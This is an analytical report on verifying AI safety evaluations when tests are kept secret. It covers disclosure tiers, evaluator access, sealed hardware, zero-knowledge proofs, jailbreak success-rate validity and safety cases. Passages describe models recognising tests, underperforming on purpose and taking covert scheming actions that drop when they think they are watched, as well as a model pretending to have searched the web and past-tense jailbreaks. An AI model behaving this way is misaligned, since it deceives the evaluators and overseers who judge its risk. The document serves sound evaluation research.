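Car regulators have dealt with a product that passed a repeatable test and behaved differently outside it. In American laboratories, engineers measure a car's exhaust while it runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed this test. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagen models and drove them on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the other up to 20 times.

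In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in some Volkswagen cars detected the laboratory emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the length of the drive. The software turned the emission controls fully on only during the test, so a second laboratory could have repeated the official procedure and got the same low emissions readings. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. The European Union has since added road tests to its approval process for new cars.

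A regulator that checks AI models should include some tests that neither the developer nor the model can easily recognise. It could open ordinary customer accounts without telling the company and use unseen tasks that resemble real requests, so that the developer couldn't prepare a special version for the inspector. The regulator would still need official tests, because ordinary accounts have the safeguards switched on. Secret tests could show whether those safeguards work for customers, but the regulator would need the developer's help to find out what the model can do without them.

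## How can a test be repeated when it cannot be published?

A developer can let a few trusted outsiders examine or rerun a secret test under supervision and publish only their verdict. Two newer techniques would require less trust: hardware that hides the model and the test from everyone, and mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer. Neither has yet been used on a frontier model for a test comparable to the 200 cyber-security tasks.

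### What has to stay secret, and from whom

The best reason for secrecy is that the test may be dangerous. A biology test may contain questions whose answers would help someone make a weapon, and the transcript of a successful cyber-attack shows how to carry it out. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that transcripts can also expose weaknesses in the safeguards. If the 200 tasks use old flaws that software makers have already fixed, they may be fairly harmless, but the prompts and scaffold that worked best could help an attacker who has the released model. Danger does not justify withholding the number of attempts, the token budget, the 25% threshold or the grader's error rate, because none of these would help someone break into a network.

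Trade secrets are a weaker reason. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what a company may want to hide from competitors, including the model's architecture, its training methods and how it uses extra computing power when answering. A second team needs almost none of this, because it can run a model without knowing how the developer built it. The main exception is a valuable scaffold, which the team has to use even if it never sees the code. A company may also want to hide which version it is testing, so that it can show evaluators one model and sell customers another. That isn't a legitimate trade secret, and Bucknall and colleagues note that an arbitrary identification number would distinguish versions without revealing anything about them.

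The model also needs protection. Its weights are expensive to produce, and a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards. Even without the weights, evaluators who can see the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens may be able to work out part of its architecture. These are strong reasons not to hand over the weights, but not to stop outsiders from using the model on the developer's servers, which is all that most reruns require.

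The last reason, contamination, applies even to harmless tests, because later models may learn the answers from published questions. In a test of dangerous abilities, this usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In a test of safeguards, it can make a model look safer than it is, because the model learns to refuse the published requests but may still answer slightly different ones. A developer can reduce contamination by publishing only some of the tasks, such as the 60 it used for tuning prompts, and releasing the rest when it retires the test.

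Even if a test is never published, an evaluator who runs it on the developer's servers sends the developer every question. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and held back their fully private one. Some companies offer not to store customers' data, but evaluators can't check whether they keep this promise.

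Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret. They argue that most proposals protect only the developer. One argument for letting the developer watch is that it usually knows best how to get results from its model. After an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. But evaluators could get much of that help by asking for more information about the model, without revealing their test questions.

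### Three tiers of disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for handling claims that rest on secret tests. It covers papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. Under its central rule, authors may keep evidence secret if they weaken the claim to match what reviewers could examine.

Authors would begin with a claim inventory, a list of every safety claim in the paper. For each claim, they would name the materials needed to check it, say who may see them, and describe any uncertainty the secrecy creates. They would also write a scope statement covering the model version, the test environment, the prompts, graders and safeguards used, and what might make the result differ in real use. If the scope statement is missing or vague, reviewers would treat the claim as limited even if all the evidence is public.

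Each claim would then go into one of three tiers. In the public tier, which is the default, authors must release enough for anyone to rerun the test. In the controlled tier, a confidential panel or approved auditors see the materials, while the public gets a summary, the reasons for the redactions and a statement from the reviewers. The restricted tier is for claims whose evidence authors cannot show even to a panel. Authors may mention such a claim as background, but may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold, has adequate safeguards or is fit for release.

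The developer of the 200-task test might sort its claims as follows.

| Claim | Tier | Who sees the evidence | What the developer may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| With safeguards on, the model refuses 95% of the harmful requests in a published set | Public | Everyone | The safeguards stop this share of these requests |
| The model solves fewer than 25% of the 200 tasks | Controlled | The panel gets the tasks, scaffold, grader, transcripts and access to the checkpoint | The model is below the threshold, within the stated scope |
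| In a secret test on power-station software, the model found nothing useful | Restricted | Nobody outside the company and its partners | Nothing about release; the result is background only |

For the second claim, the scope statement would record that the developer tested the non-refusing variant of release candidate 3 on simulated networks, with content filters off, three attempts per task and 2 million tokens per attempt. It would also list the caveats that the grader makes some mistakes, that a larger budget might raise the score, and that the model may have recognised the test. The developer could report that the model solved 18% of these tasks under these conditions, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 23%, and that a panel had examined the evidence. It could no longer claim without qualification that its model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous.

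The criteria for the public tier cover misuse, security, privacy and legal risks but omit contamination, even though publishing a harmless test can still ruin it. But Vishwarupe and colleagues let authors publish substitute data sets in the public tier, which would solve part of the problem.

An invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B illustrates the controlled tier. The paper claims that the model is below a danger threshold for weapons of mass destruction, based on 2,400 secret prompts. The panel finds the claim adequately supported, with three caveats: the AI grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample, the testers used no scaffold, and nobody checked whether the model knew it was being tested. The example shows how much a reader could learn without seeing any of the prompts. But the panel seems too lenient. An 8% disagreement rate would affect about 190 of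 the 2,400 prompts, and the panel accepts the claim even though the paper includes no analysis of whether errors on that scale could push the model over the threshold.

### Leaks, captured reviewers and companies that walk away

One objection is that confidential reviewers might leak dangerous material. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that medical ethics boards, reviewers of classified research and teams that handle unpublished software flaws already work with sensitive information. Their panel would read the materials on a host's secure systems, and the host, such as a government AI institute, would record every access and forbid local copies. This is a good answer for most tests. However, the records could help trace a leak but not undo it, so the restricted tier may be the right choice for the most dangerous biological material.

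Another worry is that the reviewers, like private auditors, would be too close to the companies. The panel's five to seven members would serve fixed three-year terms. They would step aside from reviewing a paper if they had written with one of its authors in the past five years or received money from the company in the past two. A senior committee would choose the host, so authors could not pick a lenient one. These rules are stricter than those for auditors in Illinois, whom the developer chooses and pays. One weakness is that staff of evaluation organisations could sit on the panel as long as no single developer provided most of their employer's funding. Staff of an organisation that got 45% of its income from one company would qualify, although the rule on recent funding might stop them from reviewing that company's papers. Government institutes also depend on developers' goodwill for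 early access to models.

The objection that companies would stop submitting papers is harder to answer. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that developers want the prestige of peer review, and that readers can learn something about a claim when a company refuses to show evidence for it even in confidence. They are right about refusals, but prestige matters less than they suggest, because developers make their most important safety claims in system cards on their own websites. OpenAI did not need a conference to accept Astra's system card before releasing the model, and stricter conference rules would not have changed that.

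The panel would also be small. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a trial with at most five papers per conference and 40 to 60 hours of work on each. Divided among the members, that is roughly 6 to 12 hours per person per paper, enough to read the plan and a sample of transcripts but probably not to rebuild and rerun 200 hacking tasks. Experts in the controlled tier would therefore usually examine a test without reproducing it.

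If a regulator adopted the tiers, they would apply to system cards, and companies could not avoid them by publishing elsewhere. A regulator would need answers before a release, whereas a conference can take months. It would have to review many claims for each model, so it would need more staff than a panel of volunteers, and it would need legal powers to obtain the materials. Those powers would make the restricted tier much smaller, because a company could hardly say that nobody may see its evidence if an official with security clearance has a right to see it.

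The rule about weakening claims would have to change the most. Researchers can delete a sentence from a conference paper, but a developer with a restricted claim still wants to release its model. The regulator would have to decide whether the remaining evidence was enough and, if not, whether to stop the release or only forbid the company from advertising the model as safe. Restricting the advertising might fit within existing bans on misleading statements, but stopping the release would amount to a licensing system, which neither California nor New York has. Vishwarupe and colleagues stress that their conference would judge the evidence and not certify any model as safe. That distinction would be hard to maintain once a government agency issued the verdicts.

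### What outside evaluators need to see

Confidential review works only if the reviewers get enough access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. With black-box access, evaluators can send requests to the model and read its answers. With grey-box access, they can also see some of its internal workings, such as token probabilities, and train it further on their own data. With white-box access, they can examine and change its internal calculations. The levels also cover what evaluators are told about the model and how much time they get.

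These levels were designed for evaluators who run their own tests, so they do not fit reruns perfectly. The last column shows what each level would permit.

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | Kinds of reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, a version without refusal training, and filters that evaluators can switch off | System prompt, details of safeguards and brief assurances about internal tests; at least 20 business days | Independent replication with new tasks. Reproduction only if the developer has published its test |
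| AL2 | Grey-box, including further training and control over sampling | Also the usual settings and a detailed description of the developer's tests; at least 20 business days | Also close reproduction of simple question sets, if evaluators have the questions |
| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal reports, transcripts and the scaffold's design; more than 20 business days | Also recounting published scores from transcripts, and reproduction of agent tests if the developer adds the tasks and test machines |

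At AL1, a team could write its own cyber-security tasks and run them on the right checkpoint, but it would have to take the developer's word about the original 36 successes. OpenAI once gave METR a similar assurance, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. AL2 would help the team find out whether the developer had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, because further training can reveal abilities that prompts miss. Only AL3 includes the transcripts, which the team needs to check the marking. Even there, the list does not mention the grader's code or copies of the test machines. A regulator that wanted reruns would have to add both, along with access to the old checkpoint after the company has replaced it.

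Charnock and colleagues think that developers could provide AL2 today without serious security risks, since the model can stay on their servers. They match the three levels to the European Code of Practice, with AL1 as the minimum, but the Code's terms are too imprecise to confirm the match. In practice, access has sometimes fallen short even of AL1. AISI and Apollo, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed frontier model, although experiments with open models suggest that it is the best way to catch a model that deliberately performs badly.

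More access for evaluators does not protect their own secrets. At every level, their tasks normally still pass through the developer's servers.

### A secret test inside sealed hardware

Some processors can create a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses such an environment to run a secret test on a secret model.

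1. The tester and the regulator agree on the tasks and the program that will mark the answers.
2. The computer loads published software into the sealed area. The chip computes a hash of this software and signs it with a key that nobody can extract, so both sides can check that they are dealing with the right software.
3. The developer sends the model and the tester sends the tasks, both encrypted so that only the sealed area can read them.
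4. The software runs the test and releases a single overall score.
5. The chip signs a certificate that links this score to the hashes of the model, the tasks and the marking program. A public log stores the certificate.

Customers could later use the model in another sealed area, which would compare the model's hash with the one in the log. The comparison would show them whether they were using the tested version, and would expose a switch like the one with Llama 4 Maverick. The tester could reuse the tasks without worrying that the developer had copied them.

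The prototype is far from being able to handle a frontier model. Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. Their sealed area could use only ordinary processors, not the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models, so they had to compress the model to fit. It produced fewer than 2 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. At those rates, the 200-task test with its maximum of 1.2 billion tokens would cost about $70,000 and take one machine more than 20 years, even with this small model.

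Newer GPUs have sealed areas of their own, and Schnabl and colleagues expect these to cut the extra cost to about five times that of an ordinary run. When they wrote, however, a sealed area could not span several GPUs, as the largest models require. Compression is also a problem for safety tests. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9%, though other differences in the set-up explain part of the gap. A gap of that size could put the 200-task score on the wrong side of the threshold.

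People who rely on the certificate have to trust the hardware's maker, which in the prototype was Amazon. Amazon also develops AI models, so a rival might reasonably object. Researchers have broken into sealed areas, for example by measuring side effects of the calculations. Running the test on several makers' hardware would make a false certificate harder to produce, but the model or the tasks could then leak from more places.

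An agent test would be harder to seal than a list of questions. The target machines for the 200 tasks would also have to run inside the protected area, or someone could interfere with them and make the model fail. Because only the overall score is released, nobody could read the transcripts and notice if the grader had rejected correct solutions. A better design for safety tests would let a few approved reviewers read a random sample of transcripts.

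### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here, the statement is that a model with a certain hash gave certain answers, and the secret information is the model's weights. Anyone can check the proof with a published program, so nobody has to trust a chip maker.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how to do this for benchmark scores. A zkSNARK is a kind of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. The developer first publishes a hash of the weights and translates the model into a huge set of simple equations, which all hold only if every step of the calculation is correct. It runs the benchmark as usual, saves the questions and answers, and then computes a proof for each answer. A single false step would almost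 certainly make the check fail, even though checking a proof takes far less computation than running the model. The developer can then combine the proofs into one that reveals only the total score. If a customer later doubts which model gave an answer, the developer can prove that the answer came from the same weights.

The difficulty is how long the proofs take to make. The language model in this experiment had only 250,000 parameters, yet proving each token it wrote took 46 minutes. Checking the proof took less than 3 seconds. By contrast, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports that a later system, zkLLM, needed about six and a half minutes for one run of a model with 7 billion parameters.

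Progress since then has been fast. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which can prove that an answer came from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could one day help verify that companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

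FlashProve's main purpose is to show customers which model answered them, and its rules are too loose for a safety test. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that by default each proof covers one token at the end of a 1,024-token passage. FlashProve does not check the random choice between possible tokens, and it accepts replies that have been cut short. A developer that wanted a low score could stop the model just before it solved each task, and the proofs would still be valid.

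Solberg's own system, Sable, covers every token of a reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stops. On one GPU, it took 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters. If the 200-task test could be divided into pieces of that length, proving all 1.2 billion tokens would cost about $19,000 and take one GPU ten months, or a hundred GPUs about three days. The true cost would be higher, since an agent has to process much longer texts and Sable has handled at most 16,384 tokens at once. Each proof also reveals a little about the model. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, and the 200-task test could need nearly 300,000, so for now Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

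Both systems also prove the computation of a slightly different model from the original. Rounding can differ between ordinary runs, so the researchers replace the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers. In Solberg's test, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token 86% of the time. Their scores on standard benchmarks can still be close, but small differences add up over a long hacking task. A developer would have to run the safety test on the whole-number version and either release that version or show that the two are equally capable.

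*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by checking random samples of the ordinary model's calculations, with an allowance for rounding. This gives a weaker guarantee, because under the default settings a provider could replace almost half of the tokens in every reply without failing the check. That may be good enough to catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but changing a single command can make a successful attack fail. Stricter settings are available but use more resources. So far, Song has made complete proofs only for models much smaller than those frontier developers release, and part of the argument that the system keeps secret information hidden is unfinished.

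Zero-knowledge proofs also protect the tester's questions less well than sealed hardware does, because the developer makes the proof and normally has to see the questions to do so. South and colleagues suggest that a benchmark could be kept from the public by publishing only a hash of it, but a score on unknown questions is not useful evidence unless someone trustworthy has examined them. Agent tests are harder to prove because the proof would have to cover the tools, the target machines and the grader as well as the model.

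| | Sealed hardware | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Can hide the model from the tester | Yes | Yes, with FlashProve but not Sable |
| Can hide the test from the developer | Yes | Not in current systems |
| Whom readers must trust | The hardware maker | Nobody, if the mathematics and software are sound |
| Largest model in these experiments | 8 billion parameters, compressed | 400 billion parameters, whole-number version |
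| Main obstacle for the 200-task test | Large models and target machines inside the sealed area | Long texts, tools and exact agreement with the released model |

Neither technique can show that the test was a good one. South and colleagues concede that a certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A certificate would confirm the 36 successes even if the scaffold was poor. The developer could also still publish only the lowest of five certified scores, unless every run had to appear in the public log. Someone would still have to examine the tasks, the prompts and the failed attempts, and Vishwarupe and colleagues would give that work to their panel.

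## If a test can be reproduced, is the safety claim verified?

No, an outside team that reproduces a result confirms only that the developer described its test accurately and that the score was not a fluke. The safety claim also depends on assumptions about what the score means, which an exact rerun cannot check because the outside team copies them along with the tasks and settings.

### Repeatable scores that mislead

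Statisticians distinguish validity from reliability, which is how closely repeated measurements agree. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of AI safety lack validity even when the numbers are reliable. They examine attack success rates, the share of harmful requests that testers get a model to fulfil, often by using tricks called jailbreaks. Researchers use these rates to rank models by safety and jailbreaks by strength.

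Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study in which a new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established one. For the new method, the study's researchers sampled 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising, but they sampled only one answer for the established method. A model with a 1% chance of complying on each try would comply at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. A second team could reproduce both figures and still not know which jailbreak was better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

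They reran part of the experiment with the original requests and separated the effect of the settings from the effect of trying many times. The success rate on a single try stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings, so most of the apparent gain came from the number of tries. They also sampled 50 answers to each of another study's 160 requests, without using a jailbreak. A Llama 2 model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in that study had reached 88%, though with a slightly different grader.

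A grader can also make one of two equally safe models look safer. Suppose two models each comply with half of harmful requests, and the grader correctly classifies 80% of each model's answers. For the first model, it flags 90% of the harmful answers and 30% of the harmless ones, so the reported rate of harmful answers is 60%. For the second, it flags 76% and 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. Every rerun with this grader would give the same false ranking.

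Vishwarupe and colleagues are partly right to call reproducibility the standard way to find and correct such distortions. Chouldechova and colleagues could expose these problems because other researchers had published their requests, but they also had to change the experiment, since an exact rerun would have repeated the unfair comparison.

### What the developer has to assume

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions a developer makes when it argues that a model is safe because it did badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The developer assumes that it has considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that its test tasks are a good substitute for the dangerous ones, and that its testers brought out the model's full ability. The list is not meant to be complete, and a release decision also assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in the test,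 that customers get the system the developer tested, and that the threshold is in the right place.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers might be able to justify their assumptions about misuse, because testers only have to match what human attackers could think of and do. They see no current way to justify the same assumptions about a model that causes harm on its own initiative, since it might find methods no person would consider.

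Later evidence supports their doubts about foresight. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe this as a new kind of misbehaviour, which they call "calculator hacking". The deception is minor, but a test written for known problems would probably have missed it.

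### Do the tasks represent the danger?

A low score is reassuring only if a model must be able to solve such tasks to do real damage. Suppose all 200 cyber-security tasks involve breaking into servers. A model that fails them might still write an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password, so the attacker wouldn't need to break in. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a single unexpected route like this would undermine the argument for safety.

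Developers have often chosen tasks badly. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey that more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that many benchmarks do not accurately measure the ability they are supposed to measure. For example, models can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut. Tests of safeguards have similar faults. One study reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time in getting two OpenAI models to help with banned political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests behind this figure and found that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

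*Safe for Whom?* (2025) criticises safety tests for ignoring who is using a model and for what purpose. In the 200-task test, the model works alone. A skilled attacker could correct its mistakes and get it past the point where it usually fails, so a model with a low score might still be very useful to them.

The developer could support its choice of tasks by comparing them with records of real break-ins at small companies and asking outside experts to look for attack routes the tasks leave out. Rerunning the tasks would not show whether they were the right ones to choose.

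### The auditor who gets 30%

According to METR, developers' safety policies commonly include the intention not to underestimate a model's abilities. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers advantages that ordinary attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training and the ability to train it further. If these testers still can't misuse the model, attackers probably can't either.

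Suppose an auditor repeats the 200-task test with the developer's materials and gets the same 36 successes, or 18%. The auditor then raises the token budget per attempt from 2 million to 20 million, extends the time limit to match, and changes nothing else. The model now solves 60 tasks, or 30%, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Statement | What the two runs show |
|---|---|
| The model solves about 18% of the tasks with 2 million tokens per attempt | Verified |
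| The developer reported all its runs | Not shown |
| The model solves fewer than 25% of these tasks, whatever the budget | Refuted |
| The model can solve at most 30% of these tasks | Not shown; a larger budget might raise the score again |
| The model would be useful to real attackers | Not shown; this depends on how closely the tasks resemble real attacks |

The developer followed its plan and reported the result accurately, but its safety claim was too broad. According to the plan, the model solves fewer than 25% of tasks that resemble attacks on a small company's network. The claim did not specify a budget, and the auditor has shown that whether the claim is true depends on the budget.

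The budget of 20 million tokens allows a fair comparison with the human testers, though the developer might object that few attackers would pay for it. At $10 per million tokens, an attempt would cost at most $200, or $600 for the three attempts at each task. The 25% threshold came from a comparison with three junior testers who each worked on a task for up to four hours. At $50 an hour, their time would also cost up to $600, ten times what the original token budget allowed. If the higher score had required $60,000 per task, the developer could more reasonably have kept its claim and added a limit on the attacker's budget.

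If the model had still solved only 36 tasks with the larger budget, that result would have supported the safety claim more than several further exact reruns would have. A good audit should therefore include an exact rerun and some deliberate changes to the test.

Astra's rating changed in a similar way. OpenAI needed additional evaluations to conclude that the model met the Critical threshold, and repeating the preliminary tests would probably not have settled the question.

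### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave better than it does in ordinary use, or hide an ability by failing on purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. They also report that models have deliberately underperformed in experiments.

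Williams and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The 200 hacking tasks would probably be just as easy to recognise.

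This does not prove that the model behaved differently in those tests. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that whether a model detects a test and whether it changes its behaviour as a result can vary partly independently. But it also describes experiments on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly that they were being tested, and covert actions could increase when researchers suppressed this reasoning. The original tests had therefore made the models look safer than they were.

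The problem seems worse for tests of how a model tends to behave than for tests of what it can do. Williams and colleagues found that in alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. They found no such reasoning in tests of ability. However, a model could recognise a test without mentioning it, and their method would miss this.

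*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model that behaves dangerously only when a certain feature is present, which happens with probability ε in test tasks and δ in real use. If ε is tiny and δ is large, testers learn little about the real risk from the model's answers. For example, if the feature appears in one in 1,000 test tasks but in 30% of real uses, a random set of 200 tasks has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of not containing it, and a second team that runs the same set would then miss it too.

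One solution is to make tests more like real use. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then estimated how often the new model would misbehave after release. GPT-5.2 judged these simulated conversations to be tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real figures. Across several GPT-5 releases, when the frequency of a kind of banned content changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it did not do better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The simulation would also be unlikely to find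 rare disasters, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

The most realistic test may also be the hardest for outsiders to reproduce, because it uses private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Outsiders could rerun the WildChat test, but with a less accurate picture of how people use the model now.

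### The deployed system and the threshold

A hash can show that the developer released the weights it tested, but customers use those weights as part of a larger system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that developers may never have tested a safeguard with the permissions and components that customers use. The 200-task plan bans internet access. If customers can connect the model to the web and a company's email, it may complete tasks that it failed in the test.

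Small differences between the test software and the system that serves customers can make predictions much less accurate. Williams and colleagues predicted that calculator hacking would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of the error to such differences. If the two systems had matched perfectly, their largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

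After testing a model, developers may also change it in ways that a benchmark doesn't detect. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed. A developer that made this change could rerun its benchmark, get nearly the same score and wrongly conclude that the model was as safe as before.

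Choosing the threshold is the least certain step in the 200-task test. The developer chose 25% because a few junior testers did about that well, and assumed that a weaker model would add little danger. But a model can attack far more targets at once than a few people can. If the tasks were typical of real networks, a model with an 18% success rate could break into about 180 of 1,000 small companies. Whether 18% is tolerable depends on how many attackers would use the model, what it would cost them and how quickly companies could respond, none of which the score measures.

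Some developers use thresholds as an early warning so they can prepare safeguards before a later model becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only if the warning signs appear first and leave enough time to act. They think nobody can yet justify that assumption, because models may gain the ability that serves as a warning at the same time as the dangerous one.

### Training for a known test

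A fixed, known testing plan could make some of these problems worse. A developer could train its model to fail the 200 tasks without removing the underlying ability, or teach its filters to block exactly the requests in a safeguards test. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers who check their progress on the same requests every week will naturally fix the failures they see, and the score will improve faster than the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people got around a model's safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense, so blocking the tested wording may achieve little.

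A fixed plan could also discourage better methods. If a tester finds a stronger scaffold halfway through, using it would mean departing from the plan, explaining why and perhaps delaying the release, so the easiest choice would be to finish the weaker test.

The first part of the objection is strongest for a standard test that every company must use for years. When a developer writes its own test, it already knows the tasks and can tune for them whether or not it has registered a plan. Unseen tests from a regulator are a good defence in both cases, but the regulator has to keep replacing them because a developer may learn the tasks each time it hosts a test.

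Dated amendments can solve much of the second problem. The tester with the stronger scaffold could add a dated note to the plan, describing the change and stating whether anyone has seen results yet. The developer would then run both versions and publish both scores. A sensible rule would let testers add stronger methods at any time but never discard a result that the original plan required. If the new scaffold raised the score from 18% to 30%, the higher figure would count. Taking the highest of many scores would sometimes exaggerate a model's ability by chance, but the developer could check for this by rerunning the version that scored highest.

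Independent replication helps with both problems. The second team can use better methods, and a model trained to fail the original tasks may well succeed on new ones. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These evaluations depend on how much access the company gives. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

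### Safety cases

Bengio and colleagues define a safety case as an organised argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. A safety case breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see which assumption the evidence fails to support.

The invented developer's main claim might be that releasing the model will not make break-ins at small companies much more likely. The argument could look like this.

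| Step in the argument | Possible evidence | Could rerunning a test check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, the model solves fewer than 25% of the tasks at any budget an attacker would pay for | Scores at several budgets | Yes |
| The tasks cover the main ways attackers get in | Records of real break-ins; a search by outside experts for missing routes | No |
| The model did not hold back | Further training; tasks that are hard to recognise as tests | Partly |
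| The released system is no more dangerous than the tested one | Matching hashes; tests with the tools customers use | Partly |
| A model that scores below 25% adds little danger | Human baseline; data on real attacks | Partly, by repeating the human study |

Reproducible tests belong mainly in the first row. The auditor's score of 30% would refute that step, so the developer could no longer argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous. The developer could still try to show that its safeguards would stop attackers, as OpenAI did with Astra, but that would be a different safety case and would need reproducible tests of the safeguards.

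OpenAI began working towards safety cases in 2026. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of protection: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and defences against misuse and misalignment after public release. A safety case would need evidence that each layer works.

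*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) identified three obstacles: the methods were immature, nobody knew how to reliably assure the safety of more dangerous future systems, and developers and regulators lacked the capacity to review the arguments properly. The third obstacle is especially important because a developer writing its own safety case has a reason to make weak evidence sound convincing. Reviewers should try to refute each step, as the auditor did by raising the token budget.

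Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions, justify each one, and have outside experts review them. If the experts found the justifications inadequate, the developer would have to stop development. They acknowledge that nobody can yet justify many of these assumptions, so a strict version of the rule could halt much frontier development now. People who think the danger is remote will find this excessive, while those who think a single mistake could be catastrophic may find it reasonable to put the burden of proof on the developer. Regulators could require developers to list and justify their assumptions without the automatic halt. If the invented developer had to disclose that it had tested only one token budget, a regulator would know to ask for a test with a larger one before relying on the 18%.
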